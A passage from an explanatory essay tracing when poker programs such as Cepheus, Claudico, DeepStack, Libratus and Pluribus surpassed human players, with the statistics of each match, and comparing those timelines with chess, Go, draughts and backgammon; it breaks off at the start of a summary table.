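People's results against Cepheus offer a rough human comparison for the curve. Bowling and colleagues let visitors play it on a website, and 821 usernames played at least 500 hands. They sorted the players into five groups using half of each player's hands, then measured the groups on the other half, so that luck in the first half would not inflate the top group's results. From the weakest group to the strongest, the players lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/h.

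Even the top fifth of the players did no better than PsOpti4. They were all website visitors who chose to take part, and few are likely to have been professionals, so the figures are weak evidence about the best humans. But the results suggest that a 2003 program was already about as good as the better amateurs, which is consistent with PsOpti1's results against people.

### CFR+ and Cepheus

By 2012 the remaining problem was abstraction. Larger models of the game made the programs less exploitable, but each increase in size helped less. Johanson recalls that exploitability seemed likely to reach 1 mbb/h only when the model was as large as hold'em itself.

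The Alberta group therefore needed to solve the whole game. It has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or about 14 trillion if equivalent suits are treated as the same. This was roughly a thousand times more than anyone had managed. In 1997 Daphne Koller, who had helped develop the linear programming method behind PsOpti, and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a game as large as full-scale poker.

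Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer from Finland, developed the method that made it possible, a variant of CFR called CFR+. In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), he reported that it converged more than ten times as fast as CFR. Its main change is to reset any negative total regret to zero after each pass.

Suppose an action has built up a total regret of −100 under CFR, but the opponent's strategy then changes and the action becomes better than the current mix by 1 on every pass. CFR will not play it again until the total rises above zero, which takes more than 100 passes. CFR+ would have kept the total at zero instead of letting it go negative, so it starts playing the action again after one pass.

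CFR+ also updates the two players in turn instead of together, and goes through the entire game on every pass instead of sampling the cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes another change, giving later passes more weight in the average strategy. Cepheus did not need this weighting because its makers found that the current strategy was less exploitable than the average, so they discarded the average.

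CFR+ has worked better than its theory can explain. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues gave it theoretical support in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), but Johanson wrote a year later that they had only an intuition for why it was so fast. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) showed that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very bad mistakes, and introduced a variant that outperformed it in every game tested.

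Storing the strategy and regrets for the full game would have taken 262 terabytes. Tammelin's compression method reduced this to under 11 terabytes, which fit across the local disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The group ran 1,579 passes of about an hour each, which took 68.5 days and used 900 core-years of computing.

The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. The group announced it in *Science* in January 2015 and called the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that secures the game's value from the start for both players, even if that strategy doesn't give the best reply to every possible mistake.

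"Essentially" refers to the small remaining gap. Bowling and colleagues imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and who uses the best possible counter-strategy without a single error. That comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5,000 mbb, so the standard error over the lifetime is

5,000 / √61,000,000 = 0.64 mbb/h.

To be 95% confident that Cepheus was beatable, the player would need to finish at least 1.64 standard errors ahead, or 1.05 mbb/h, but the expected profit is only 0.986 mbb/h. The player would also have about a 6% chance of being behind after the 70 years. This threshold depends on how long a human can play, and a computer could play that many hands far sooner. But a match was unnecessary because the exploitability calculation had already given the exact size of the gap.

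The solution also settled some arguments between players. It proved that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. It supported the common view that the dealer should open by raising or folding and almost never just call. Contrary to the view of some strong players, Cepheus as dealer almost never makes the last permitted raise before the shared cards are dealt, even with a pair of aces. When it is not the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do.

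### Superhuman or unbeatable

Johanson distinguishes two milestones: beating the best people, in 2008, and solving the game, in January 2015. Superhuman play requires only the first. A program can reach it, as Polaris did, while still being far from unbeatable, if people cannot find its weaknesses.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates superhuman limit hold'em to Cepheus in 2015, 18 years after Loki's better-than-average play in 1997. If Polaris is the end point instead, the interval is 11 years, ending in 2008. The Polaris date is better for comparison with backgammon, because backgammon programs passed the best players without anyone solving the game.

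There is still some doubt about whether Polaris was superhuman in 2008. None of its opponents that year played more than 1,500 hands against it in the competition, and Gautam Rao had needed 3,700 hands against PsOpti1 before he changed his approach. In a much longer match, a specialist such as Hawrilenko might have found some of the weaknesses implied by Polaris's exploitability figure. Johanson expected most of the limit programs competing around 2015 to beat both Polaris and the top human players, but no one arranged a third match to check. Superhuman play in heads-up limit therefore probably dates from 2008, and certainly from no later than January 2015.

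## No-limit hold'em from 2015 to today: two players, then six

Cepheus came close to a perfect strategy by going through all of heads-up limit hold'em more than 1,500 times. No computer can go through the no-limit game even once, because the players choose the size of their bets. In the version researchers use, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and the big blind is 100. The dealer can open by raising to any whole number from 200 to 20,000, which gives 19,801 possible raises, compared with one in limit hold'em. The opponent can then re-raise by any amount at least as large. The two players can therefore raise and re-raise once each in about 97 million ways before the first shared card is dealt.

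Each later bet multiplies this number. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm put the total at 10¹⁶¹ decision points, more than 10¹⁴⁶ times as many as in limit. If computers doubled in speed every year, they would take nearly 500 years to close that gap.

Programmers therefore kept solving smaller models, in which players could make only a few sizes of bet. But a real opponent can bet any amount, so the program had to treat an unfamiliar bet as one it knew. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, gives the rule that his team used. If the nearest known sizes are A and B, as fractions of the pot, the program treats a bet of x as A with probability

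(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Suppose an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x = 0.2, and the program can represent only "no bet" (A = 0) and a bet of a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The formula gives 0.05/(0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6, so one time in six the program acts as if the opponent had not bet, and it uses the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

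Ganzfried built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. From 24 April to 8 May 2015, it played 80,000 hands in a Pittsburgh casino against four heads-up no-limit specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Ganzfried calls this the first such match between people and a program, although ORAC had played champions at no-limit in 1984. Polk ranked himself first in the world, Kim second and Li third, and other players also ranked Polk first.

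The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 92 mbb/h. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of significance. The poker press called it a human win, as in Card Player's headline *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*.

Calling this result a "tie" is misleading. The match did not prove that the humans were better, but it gave no reason to think the two sides were equal. Ganzfried, who had every reason to defend the program, called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If those levels refer to two-sided tests, the standard error was about 50 mbb/h, and the 95% range for the humans' true edge runs from roughly zero to 190 mbb/h. Nearly three-quarters of that range lies above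 50 mbb/h, which professionals consider a sizable margin.

The individual scores are much harder to interpret. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reports that Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Les played the same deals as Polk with the hands swapped, and Kim did the same with Li, so the luck of the deal cancels out only when each pair's scores are combined. Polk and Les together won 33 mbb/h, and Kim and Li together won 150 mbb/h.

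The best human players also differ widely from one another. Ganzfried notes that Polk had beaten another leading player, Ben Sulsky, by 247 mbb/h over 15,000 hands, and that Kim had beaten Nick Frame by 139 mbb/h over the same number. Luck could account for much of either margin. Still, judging by these figures, Claudico seems to have been weaker than the very best specialists but not far below the rest.

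Claudico's worst mistakes came from misreading bet sizes. In one hand, it folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the first shared cards, after putting in nearly half its chips. It needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify a call, and it would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's pair of nines. It folded because it had rounded down an earlier raise and calculated as if it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000. Polk thought this was the program's biggest weakness, since a person who noticed it could deliberately choose bet sizes that caused such errors.

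Claudico also made *overbets*, bets much larger than the pot, and sometimes bluffed with the wrong cards. When three of the shared cards are spades, holding a low spade makes a hand better for a huge bluff, because an opponent cannot use that spade in a flush. The program grouped hands with and without the low spade together as equally worthless. Its makers removed the largest bets partway through the match, but Kim told them afterwards that the humans' own analysis showed those bets were profitable.

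Polk thought Claudico was strongest in the last betting round, where it used the true size of the pot to compute a new strategy during the hand, more detailed than its stored one. Its successors did this much earlier in the hand, but researchers first had to deal with a theoretical problem.

### Why part of a poker hand cannot be solved alone

A chess program can look for the best move without considering how the position arose. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why a poker program can't do this.

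Suppose Anna tosses a coin and hides it from Ben. She can sell it, which earns her $0.50 on average if it shows heads and costs her $0.50 if it shows tails. Or she can keep it and let Ben guess which side it shows. If he is right, she pays him $1, and if he is wrong, he pays her $1.

Ben should guess heads 25% of the time. On average, Anna then earns 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 by keeping heads and loses $0.50 by keeping tails, the same as if she had sold, so she breaks even over many tosses. If the sale prices were swapped, Ben should guess heads 75% of the time. Ben needs the prices to work out how to guess, even though they no longer matter to Anna once she has kept the coin.

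Now suppose Ben starts with a rough plan based on Anna keeping three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails, so that a coin she keeps shows heads 60% of the time. *Unsafe* solving treats that 60% as fixed, so Ben always guesses heads. Anna can then average $0.75 by selling every head and keeping every tail.

*Safe* solving protects Ben against such changes. His rough plan was to guess heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise give up and pay Anna $1. Against that plan, keeping heads is worth nothing to her and keeping tails is worth $0.50. The safe method solves the guessing stage again but lets Anna take those amounts instead of playing on, so Ben must find a strategy that gives her no more than before on either side of the coin.

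The method can still be too cautious, because it protects Ben against Anna keeping heads even though she would have given up a $0.50 sale to do so. If Ben allows for that lost sale, he can use the ideal strategy.

| Ben's strategy | The most Anna can average |
|---|---|
| Rough plan | $0.50 |
| Unsafe: always guess heads | $0.75 |
| Safe: guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time | $0.25 to $0.50 |
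| Safe, allowing for the lost sale: guess heads 25% of the time | $0 |

In poker, Ben's guess corresponds to a decision late in a hand, and the sale corresponds to whatever the opponent could have done earlier. Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on three reduced versions of hold'em that were small enough for an exact calculation of exploitability, in mbb/h:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
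|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in one game but made the program nearly ten times as exploitable in another. Safe solving cut exploitability by at least a factor of four every time. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that Claudico used an unsafe solver.

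Two groups independently found ways to apply safe solving repeatedly during a hand.

### DeepStack

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. It works out a new strategy each time it has to act, plays one action from it and discards the rest, so it never stores a complete strategy.

Between actions, the program keeps only two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand it could hold. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on how much that hand should be worth to the opponent. Each new strategy must respect these limits, just as Ben's had to. The program computes each strategy from the actual pot, so it never rounds an opponent's bet.

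Solving to the end of every hand would take far too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and then relies on an evaluation function, as backgammon programs do. A backgammon position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a pair of kings in poker depends on what both players are likely to hold, given how they have bet. DeepStack's neural network therefore takes the pot size, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands as input, and outputs a separate value for every possible hand.

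To train the network, the group generated 10 million random situations with four shared cards and solved each one, which took 175 core-years. They trained a second network on a million situations with three shared cards, using the first network to supply the values after the fourth card. The limited lookahead reduced each problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduced it to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds, but gave up the formal guarantee of low exploitability.

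In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes for the best three. They played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won 492 mbb/h in chips, or 486 (± 40) after AIVAT's correction for luck. Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat them by 394 mbb/h on average, and its win was statistically significant against all of them except Martin Sturc, who won chips from the program but was 70 (± 119) mbb/h behind after the correction.

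The average of 486 is a poor guide to how DeepStack would do against the best players. The 22 who dropped out lost about 740 mbb/h, roughly what a player loses by folding every hand, and two of those who finished lost about 1,000. The five finishers with the best results lost 142 on average, which is still a large margin. However, choosing them by their results favours players who had good luck that AIVAT could not remove.

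DeepStack's resistance to a simple attack is more impressive. The attacker uses the program's strategy to work out which hands it is likely to hold, then picks the best immediate action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. The attacker's average winnings set a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. Three leading programs from the annual competition lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/h to this attack, at least four times what they would have lost by always folding. DeepStack won at least 350 mbb/h from the attacker. A cleverer attack might do better, but DeepStack did not have the large flaws typical of earlier programs.

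### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon, combined a stored plan, called a blueprint, with solving during play. The blueprint was very detailed for the first two betting rounds, which have relatively few situations. For the last two, it sorted billions of card combinations into a few million groups, and Libratus used it only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands was worth. From the third round on, and sometimes earlier, Libratus solved the rest of the hand without grouping any cards.

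If the opponent then bet an amount outside its model, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included. Brown and Sandholm called this nested solving. In a small test game, it reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/h, compared with 1,465 mbb/h for the old rounding method.

Earlier safe methods had used cautious upper limits on the value of the opponent's hands. They kept exploitability low in theory but did worse in matches than unsafe methods. Libratus used its best estimates instead. Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the parts being solved. Libratus also gave less weight to hands that the opponent should already have folded.

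In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. Each night during its match against people, it looked for opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed replies to some of these and added them to the blueprint. Players who searched for gaps during the day therefore helped the program fix them. The new replies were sound against any opponent, so they did not depend on predicting these players' habits.

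Nearly all of the program's advantage over earlier ones came from solving during play. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, by 8 (± 15) mbb/h, a margin too small to show which was stronger. The full program beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 (± 28) mbb/h.

From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. It won by 147 mbb/h overall and finished ahead of each player. The p-value was 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h. Les and Kim had also been on the human team that beat Claudico by 92 mbb/h less than two years earlier.

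The match also changed how people play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that one of the main lessons the professionals took from it was to overbet more often. Ganzfried had already suspected in 2015 that even the best human players did so too rarely.

### Which program passed the best players

DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit with statistical significance, a month before Libratus, but its opponents were weaker. The organisers chose from players who described themselves as professionals when they registered, and Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in the heads-up game. Brown and Sandholm had their own program, Libratus, to promote, but the scores support their claim. Some players lost more than they would have by folding every hand, which a heads-up specialist should not do.

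Libratus faced four leading specialists who had a financial reason to play well, and each played it for 20 days. Polk and Li, who had won the most against Claudico, were not on the team. To break even with Libratus, either would have had to be 147 mbb/h better than the four who played. Top players have differed by that much before, if Polk's result against Sulsky was more than luck, but no specialist has shown such an edge over a sample as long as this one. January 2017 is therefore a good date for the start of superhuman play in heads-up no-limit. DeepStack may have been just as strong in 2016, but nobody tested it against players that strong or published a match between the two programs.

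### What changes with a third player

An equilibrium strategy protects a player in heads-up play, but not when there are three or more players. If one opponent departs from the equilibrium, both that opponent and the player who sticks to it can lose money to a third player.

With more than two players, equilibrium strategies chosen separately may also fail to form an equilibrium together. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, illustrates this with a game in which every player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player works out a different one of these and takes a place in it, they may end up crowded together at 12, 1 and 2, which is not an equilibrium. This cannot happen with two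 players whose interests are opposed, because any equilibrium strategy for one forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Even finding an equilibrium is impractical in a large game with three or more players, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried to build a program that would beat elite professionals in practice, rather than one with an unbeatable strategy.

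### How Pluribus was built

Their program, Pluribus, plays no-limit hold'em at a table of six. It learned a blueprint strategy with a form of CFR by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play. Ordinary CFR counts every pass equally, so after 1,000 passes the first, random one still has a weight of 1/1,000. Pluribus weighted each early pass by its number, which cuts the first pass's weight to 2/(1,000 × 1,001), or about 1/500,000.

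The training took eight days on one 64-core server, a total of 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated that renting this much computing would cost about $144. Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, had used about 250,000 core-hours for the much smaller two-player game, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018).

Pluribus could use such a coarse blueprint because it followed the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that, it searched for a better strategy during play. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, which is not practical with six players, and training value networks like DeepStack's would have taken a great deal of computation. The 2018 paper had introduced a method that needed less computation in a two-player program called Modicum, which ran on an ordinary four-core processor.

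Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the method. If a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero. The program may then play rock every time because it wrongly assumes that the opponent will never adjust, and a real opponent will switch to paper.

Pluribus instead let every player in its search choose between four strategies for play beyond the point where the search stopped: the blueprint and three variants of it, one leaning towards folding, one towards calling and one towards raising. An unbalanced strategy, such as betting only with strong hands, then did badly in the search, because the simulated opponents could pick the variant that punished it. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) calls limited-depth search the most important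 improvement and estimates that it cut the computing needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

Before acting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards. During play it ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus.

### The tests against professionals

In 2019, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million in their careers. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, it won 48 mbb/h after correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. In a separate test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. The copies could not cooperate because they had no information identifying the other players. Pluribus beat the two men by an average of 32 mbb/h, with a standard error of 15.

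The evidence is weaker than it was for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the program was better and is easier to pass. It gave p = 0.028 for the table of five humans, which is significant at the 95% level, but a two-sided test gives about 0.056, which is not. If the 2015 match was judged by a two-sided test, the same test would make this result a "statistical tie" too, and a one-sided test would make the humans' win over Claudico significant.

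The two Pluribus experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, combined results at least this strong would occur by chance about once in 500 attempts.

A more serious limitation is that each player had little time to find weaknesses in Pluribus. The thirteen professionals averaged fewer than 4,000 hands each, about as many as Gautam Rao had needed to get the better of PsOpti1. Pluribus did not adapt, so any weakness would have remained. Its results held steady over the 12 days, which suggests that nobody found one.

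Pluribus was probably superhuman in 2019, though this is less certain than it was for Libratus in 2017. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University who was not involved in the work, said in NYU Tandon's *No limit* that going from two players to six was "actually a big deal", even if it might look like a small step.

Pluribus's style supported some human beliefs and contradicted others. During training, it tried *limping* (entering the pot by only matching the big blind) but gave it up except when it had already paid the small blind. But it often opened the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, which many players consider a mistake.

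### Programs for more than one game

After Pluribus, researchers turned to methods that could play several kinds of game. In 2020, Brown and three colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, which learned by self-play and searched during training as well as in matches. It treated the probability of each hand a player might hold as part of the position, which let it learn a value function much as a chess or Go program does. It used far less poker knowledge than its predecessors. Over 7,500 hands of heads-up no-limit, it beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/h, with a standard error of 69.

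Student of Games, from Google DeepMind, used a single algorithm to play chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. Its developers, including Schmid and Moravčík, published it in 2023. It beat Slumbot at poker by a small margin but was weaker than the best specialised programs at chess and Go. Its developers did not test its poker against professionals. The program shows that one method can play all four games well, but it does not change the date at which programs passed people in any of them.

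### Language models

General language models still play poker worse than programs built for it, despite being trained on a great deal of text about the game. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) tested several models on limit hold'em and the toy game Leduc. A program trained with CFR+ beat all of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. Against weaker learning programs that do not aim for an equilibrium, GPT-4o won two matches and lost one. The tested models were already old when the paper appeared.

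Newer models have played against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that has outperformed Slumbot. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test their own programs against it at heads-up no-limit. The makers of GTO Wizard AI describe it as superhuman, which is plausible for a program stronger than Slumbot, but they are judging their own product.

*PokerSkill* used this opponent in May 2026. It gave the language models rules written by human experts. For each decision, ordinary software picked out the relevant rules and limited the model to reasonable actions.

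| Language model, with expert rules | Result against GTO Wizard AI, mbb/h |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −57 (± 21) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −80 (± 29) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −87 (± 64) |

The rules cut the models' losses by 49–61%, so without them the models were losing between 110 and 225 mbb/h. That is much better than folding every hand, but far behind the specialised program. Even with the rules, all three models lost to that program by more than the 50 mbb/h that professionals regard as sizable, although the margin of error for Opus 4.7 is wide. The assisted models reportedly outperformed Slumbot, so they may well beat many human players.

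### Forms of poker without a superhuman program

Matches support a claim of superhuman play in three forms of hold'em: heads-up limit, heads-up no-limit and six-player no-limit. In the no-limit matches, players started every hand with a fixed stack, 200 big blinds with two players and 100 with six. Real cash games let players build up larger stacks. In a tournament, stacks change constantly, players drop out and prizes depend on the order of finishing, so winning the most chips per hand is no longer quite the right aim.

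There also appears to be no large published match between a program and leading professionals at full tables of nine or ten, or in limit hold'em with more than two players. The same appears true of other families of poker, such as Omaha, in which each player has four private cards, and stud, in which some of a player's cards are face up.

The lack of matches in these variants is weak evidence that people still play them better. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019), Brown said he was finished with poker because six-player hold'em "was the final milestone". Researchers have had less scientific credit to gain since then, and so little reason to pay for weeks of professional play. Depth-limited search should work in most of these variants, but nobody has yet shown that it produces a superhuman player in any of them.

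## The dates beside those of chess, Go and draughts

Backgammon programs matched the best human players in 1993, and poker programs passed the best human players between 2008 and 2019, depending on the variant. Whether that was fast or slow depends on how long programs took in other games. AI Impacts has estimated this for chess, Go and draughts, though it has little evidence for the early years of any of the three.

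### Chess from 1957 to 2006

Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote the first complete chess program around 1957. According to History of Information, it could beat an inexperienced player. Bernstein thought it played "a sort of respectable beginner's game" (quoted in chess.com's *The history of computer chess part 4: Alex Bernstein continued*).

This program is usually given a rating of 800, which comes from a graph of computer chess in Moravec's *Robot* (1998). The graph rises from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), read the first date as 1957 and thought the point probably represented Bernstein's program. The group could not find Moravec's source for the rating and warned that none of its evidence for this period seemed very reliable. Still, 800 is a typical beginner's rating, which fits Bernstein's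 description.

In 1978, Chess 4.7 lost a match to David Levy, an international master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* dates the first ratings above 2200, the level of a master, to Cray Blitz and Belle in the early 1980s. HiTech passed 2400 in 1988. Its author was Hans Berliner, who had returned to chess after writing BKG. Deep Thought then became the first program to beat a grandmaster under tournament conditions and earn a grandmaster's rating, 2552.

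Deep Thought's successor at IBM, Deep Blue, lost to Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½–2½ in 1997. Kasparov's rating had just reached a new high of 2820, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The familiar figure of four decades is the time from 1957 to the 1997 match.

Six games cannot show which player was better. Deep Blue won two, drew three and lost one, an average of 0.58 points per game with a standard deviation of about 0.34. The 95% margin of error is therefore

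1.96 × 0.34 / √6 = 0.27.

The result is consistent with a true average score between 0.31 and 0.85, which is equivalent to a rating between about 140 Elo points below Kasparov's and about 310 above it.

Regan also estimated ratings from the quality of the moves, using the later program Rybka 3 to evaluate them. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 (± 190) and Kasparov at 2585 (± 260). The 265-point difference is smaller than its combined margin of error of about 320. Regan warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3, so it may favour a machine's style of play. The same worry applies to the rollouts of TD-Gammon's match with Malcolm Davis.

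Grace illustrated her 2015 post with a different graph, from L. Stephen Coles's article *Computer Chess* in Dr. Dobb's. The graph shows computers catching up with the best humans in 1997, but Coles was apparently writing in 1993, so this was a forecast. He estimated that computers gained 40 rating points a year and the best humans 2, and calculated that they would meet at about 2820.

Coles was right about the year and even about Kasparov's rating, but he was partly lucky. He put the best program of the day at just over 2550, well below his own trend line. If he had started from 2550 in 1993 and kept the same two rates, he would have predicted that machine and human would be level in about 2000.

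### The stricter test for chess

AI Impacts dates superhuman chess from when a program's rating passed the highest any human had achieved, and does not count Deep Blue's win as proof. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), ahead of Kasparov's record of 2851 from 1999. This makes the crossing time about 49 years.

Part of the nine-year difference comes from the hardware. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with chips designed for chess, while SSDF tested programs on ordinary personal computers. At the end of 1997, the best program on its list was rated 2418, about 400 points below Kasparov. The year 2006 is therefore when a home computer passed the human record, and a larger machine could have done so earlier.

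The two ratings may also not be comparable. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. SSDF linked its list to human ratings in 2000 through games against people, but an error of just over 50 points in that link would cancel Rybka's lead. SSDF (2020) gives Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2908 from 933 games, with a margin of error of about 25 points, which covers luck in the games but not an error in the link.

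But even an error of 300 points would delay the crossing by only about two years, because the top program on the list was rated 3238 by 2008.

Matches against leading players support a similar date. The table uses the results that Regan collected.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3 out of 6 |
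| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 4 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½ out of 6 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

In 2002 and 2003, programs scored half the points against the two strongest opponents in the table, and they won both later matches. Chess programs therefore seem to have reached parity with the best players between 1997 and 2003 and to have passed them by about 2006. The forty-year figure is best read as the time to parity, and the 49-year figure as the time to superhuman play.

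### Go

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to advance from beginner level to the level of the best human players, from before 1987 to 2017. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but Grace did not know how well it played. If it was already as good as a beginner, the advance took 49 years, which is the upper limit.

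Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace relied on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go, and on estimates from a Go wiki. These suggest that programs had surpassed beginners by 1987, but don't show when they first did so.

The end date is firmer. In May 2017, the program AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Three games are too few to establish superiority, so Grace also considered a new version, announced that October, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She argued that if the May version could beat Ke more than 11% of the time, the October version would beat him more than half the time.

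This follows from the Elo formula. A score of 89% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) = 363 points.

A player who wins 11% of games against Ke is 363 rating points below him. The May version was almost certainly stronger than that, because such a player would win at least two games out of three against Ke only about 3% of the time.

The argument assumes that a program's gain against its own earlier version carries over fully to human opponents. It may not, because the new version could be unusually good at exploiting the old one's weaknesses. But the May version had just beaten the world's top player, so the October version would have been his equal even if only a small part of the gain carried over.

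### Draughts

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), programs took about 38 years to cross the range of human skill counting from 1956, or more than 33 counting from the early 1960s. Most of the data came from Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found several discrepancies, and it described the remaining data as somewhat unreliable.

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in 1951, and Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a stronger one on television in 1956. AI Impacts took this as weak evidence of beginner-level play, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. A rise in share price is poor evidence of how well a program plays. The group gives better evidence in a footnote, where it quotes a history of computer draughts according to which Samuel's program could easily beat novices.

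The later start date is based on a win against Robert Nealey, who became champion of Connecticut four years afterwards. AI Impacts dates the game to 1962 in its text but uses 1961 in its table. With 1962, the crossing time would be more than 32 years instead of more than 33. Nealey was clearly not a beginner, so programs must have passed beginner level some time before that game.

In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title. The draws suggest that the two were equal, so 1994 marks parity with Tinsley. But he was far ahead of every other human player, so Chinook was probably better than everyone else.

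Draughts programs took 13 years to go from Tinsley's level to solving the game, which researchers did in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In heads-up limit hold'em, the corresponding gap was seven years, from Polaris in 2008 to Cepheus in 2015.

Backgammon programs took about twenty years to cross the range of human skill. AI Impacts (2020) gives the same figure for the video game StarCraft, but only from beginner to high professional level.

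### Dates for backgammon and poker

The figure for backgammon depends on the dates chosen. The crossing can start in 1974, when Berliner began writing BKG, though no level of play is known for that year. It can also start in 1977, when he rated the program intermediate. It can end with parity in 1993, with the rollouts that suggested superhuman play in 1998, or in 2002, by which time the claim of superhuman play had been published.

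In Asher Ellis's table for limit hold'em poker in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, programs took more than 14 years to get from the first attempt, before 1983, to Loki's above-average play in 1997. They took another 18 years to get to Cepheus in 2015. Those 18 years leave out the part of the human range below an above-average player.

The earlier period in Ellis's table is doubtful. The first attempt it refers to is Mike Caro's ORAC, which may well have been stronger than Loki. ORAC's known matches were heads-up no-limit, while Loki played limit against several opponents. A timeline from ORAC through Loki to Cepheus therefore covers three different forms of poker. Measuring from ORAC to Libratus, which also played heads-up no-limit, gives 33 years in a single variant.

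The longest interval for poker runs from Donald Waterman's draw poker program to Pluribus in 2019. It is 49 years counted from the program's journal publication in 1970, or 51 counted from its tests in 1968.

In the table below, a "measured" date is based on a match, a rating or a calculation, and a "judged" date is based on someone's estimate of how well a program played.

| Game | Start | End | Years |
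|---|---|---|---|
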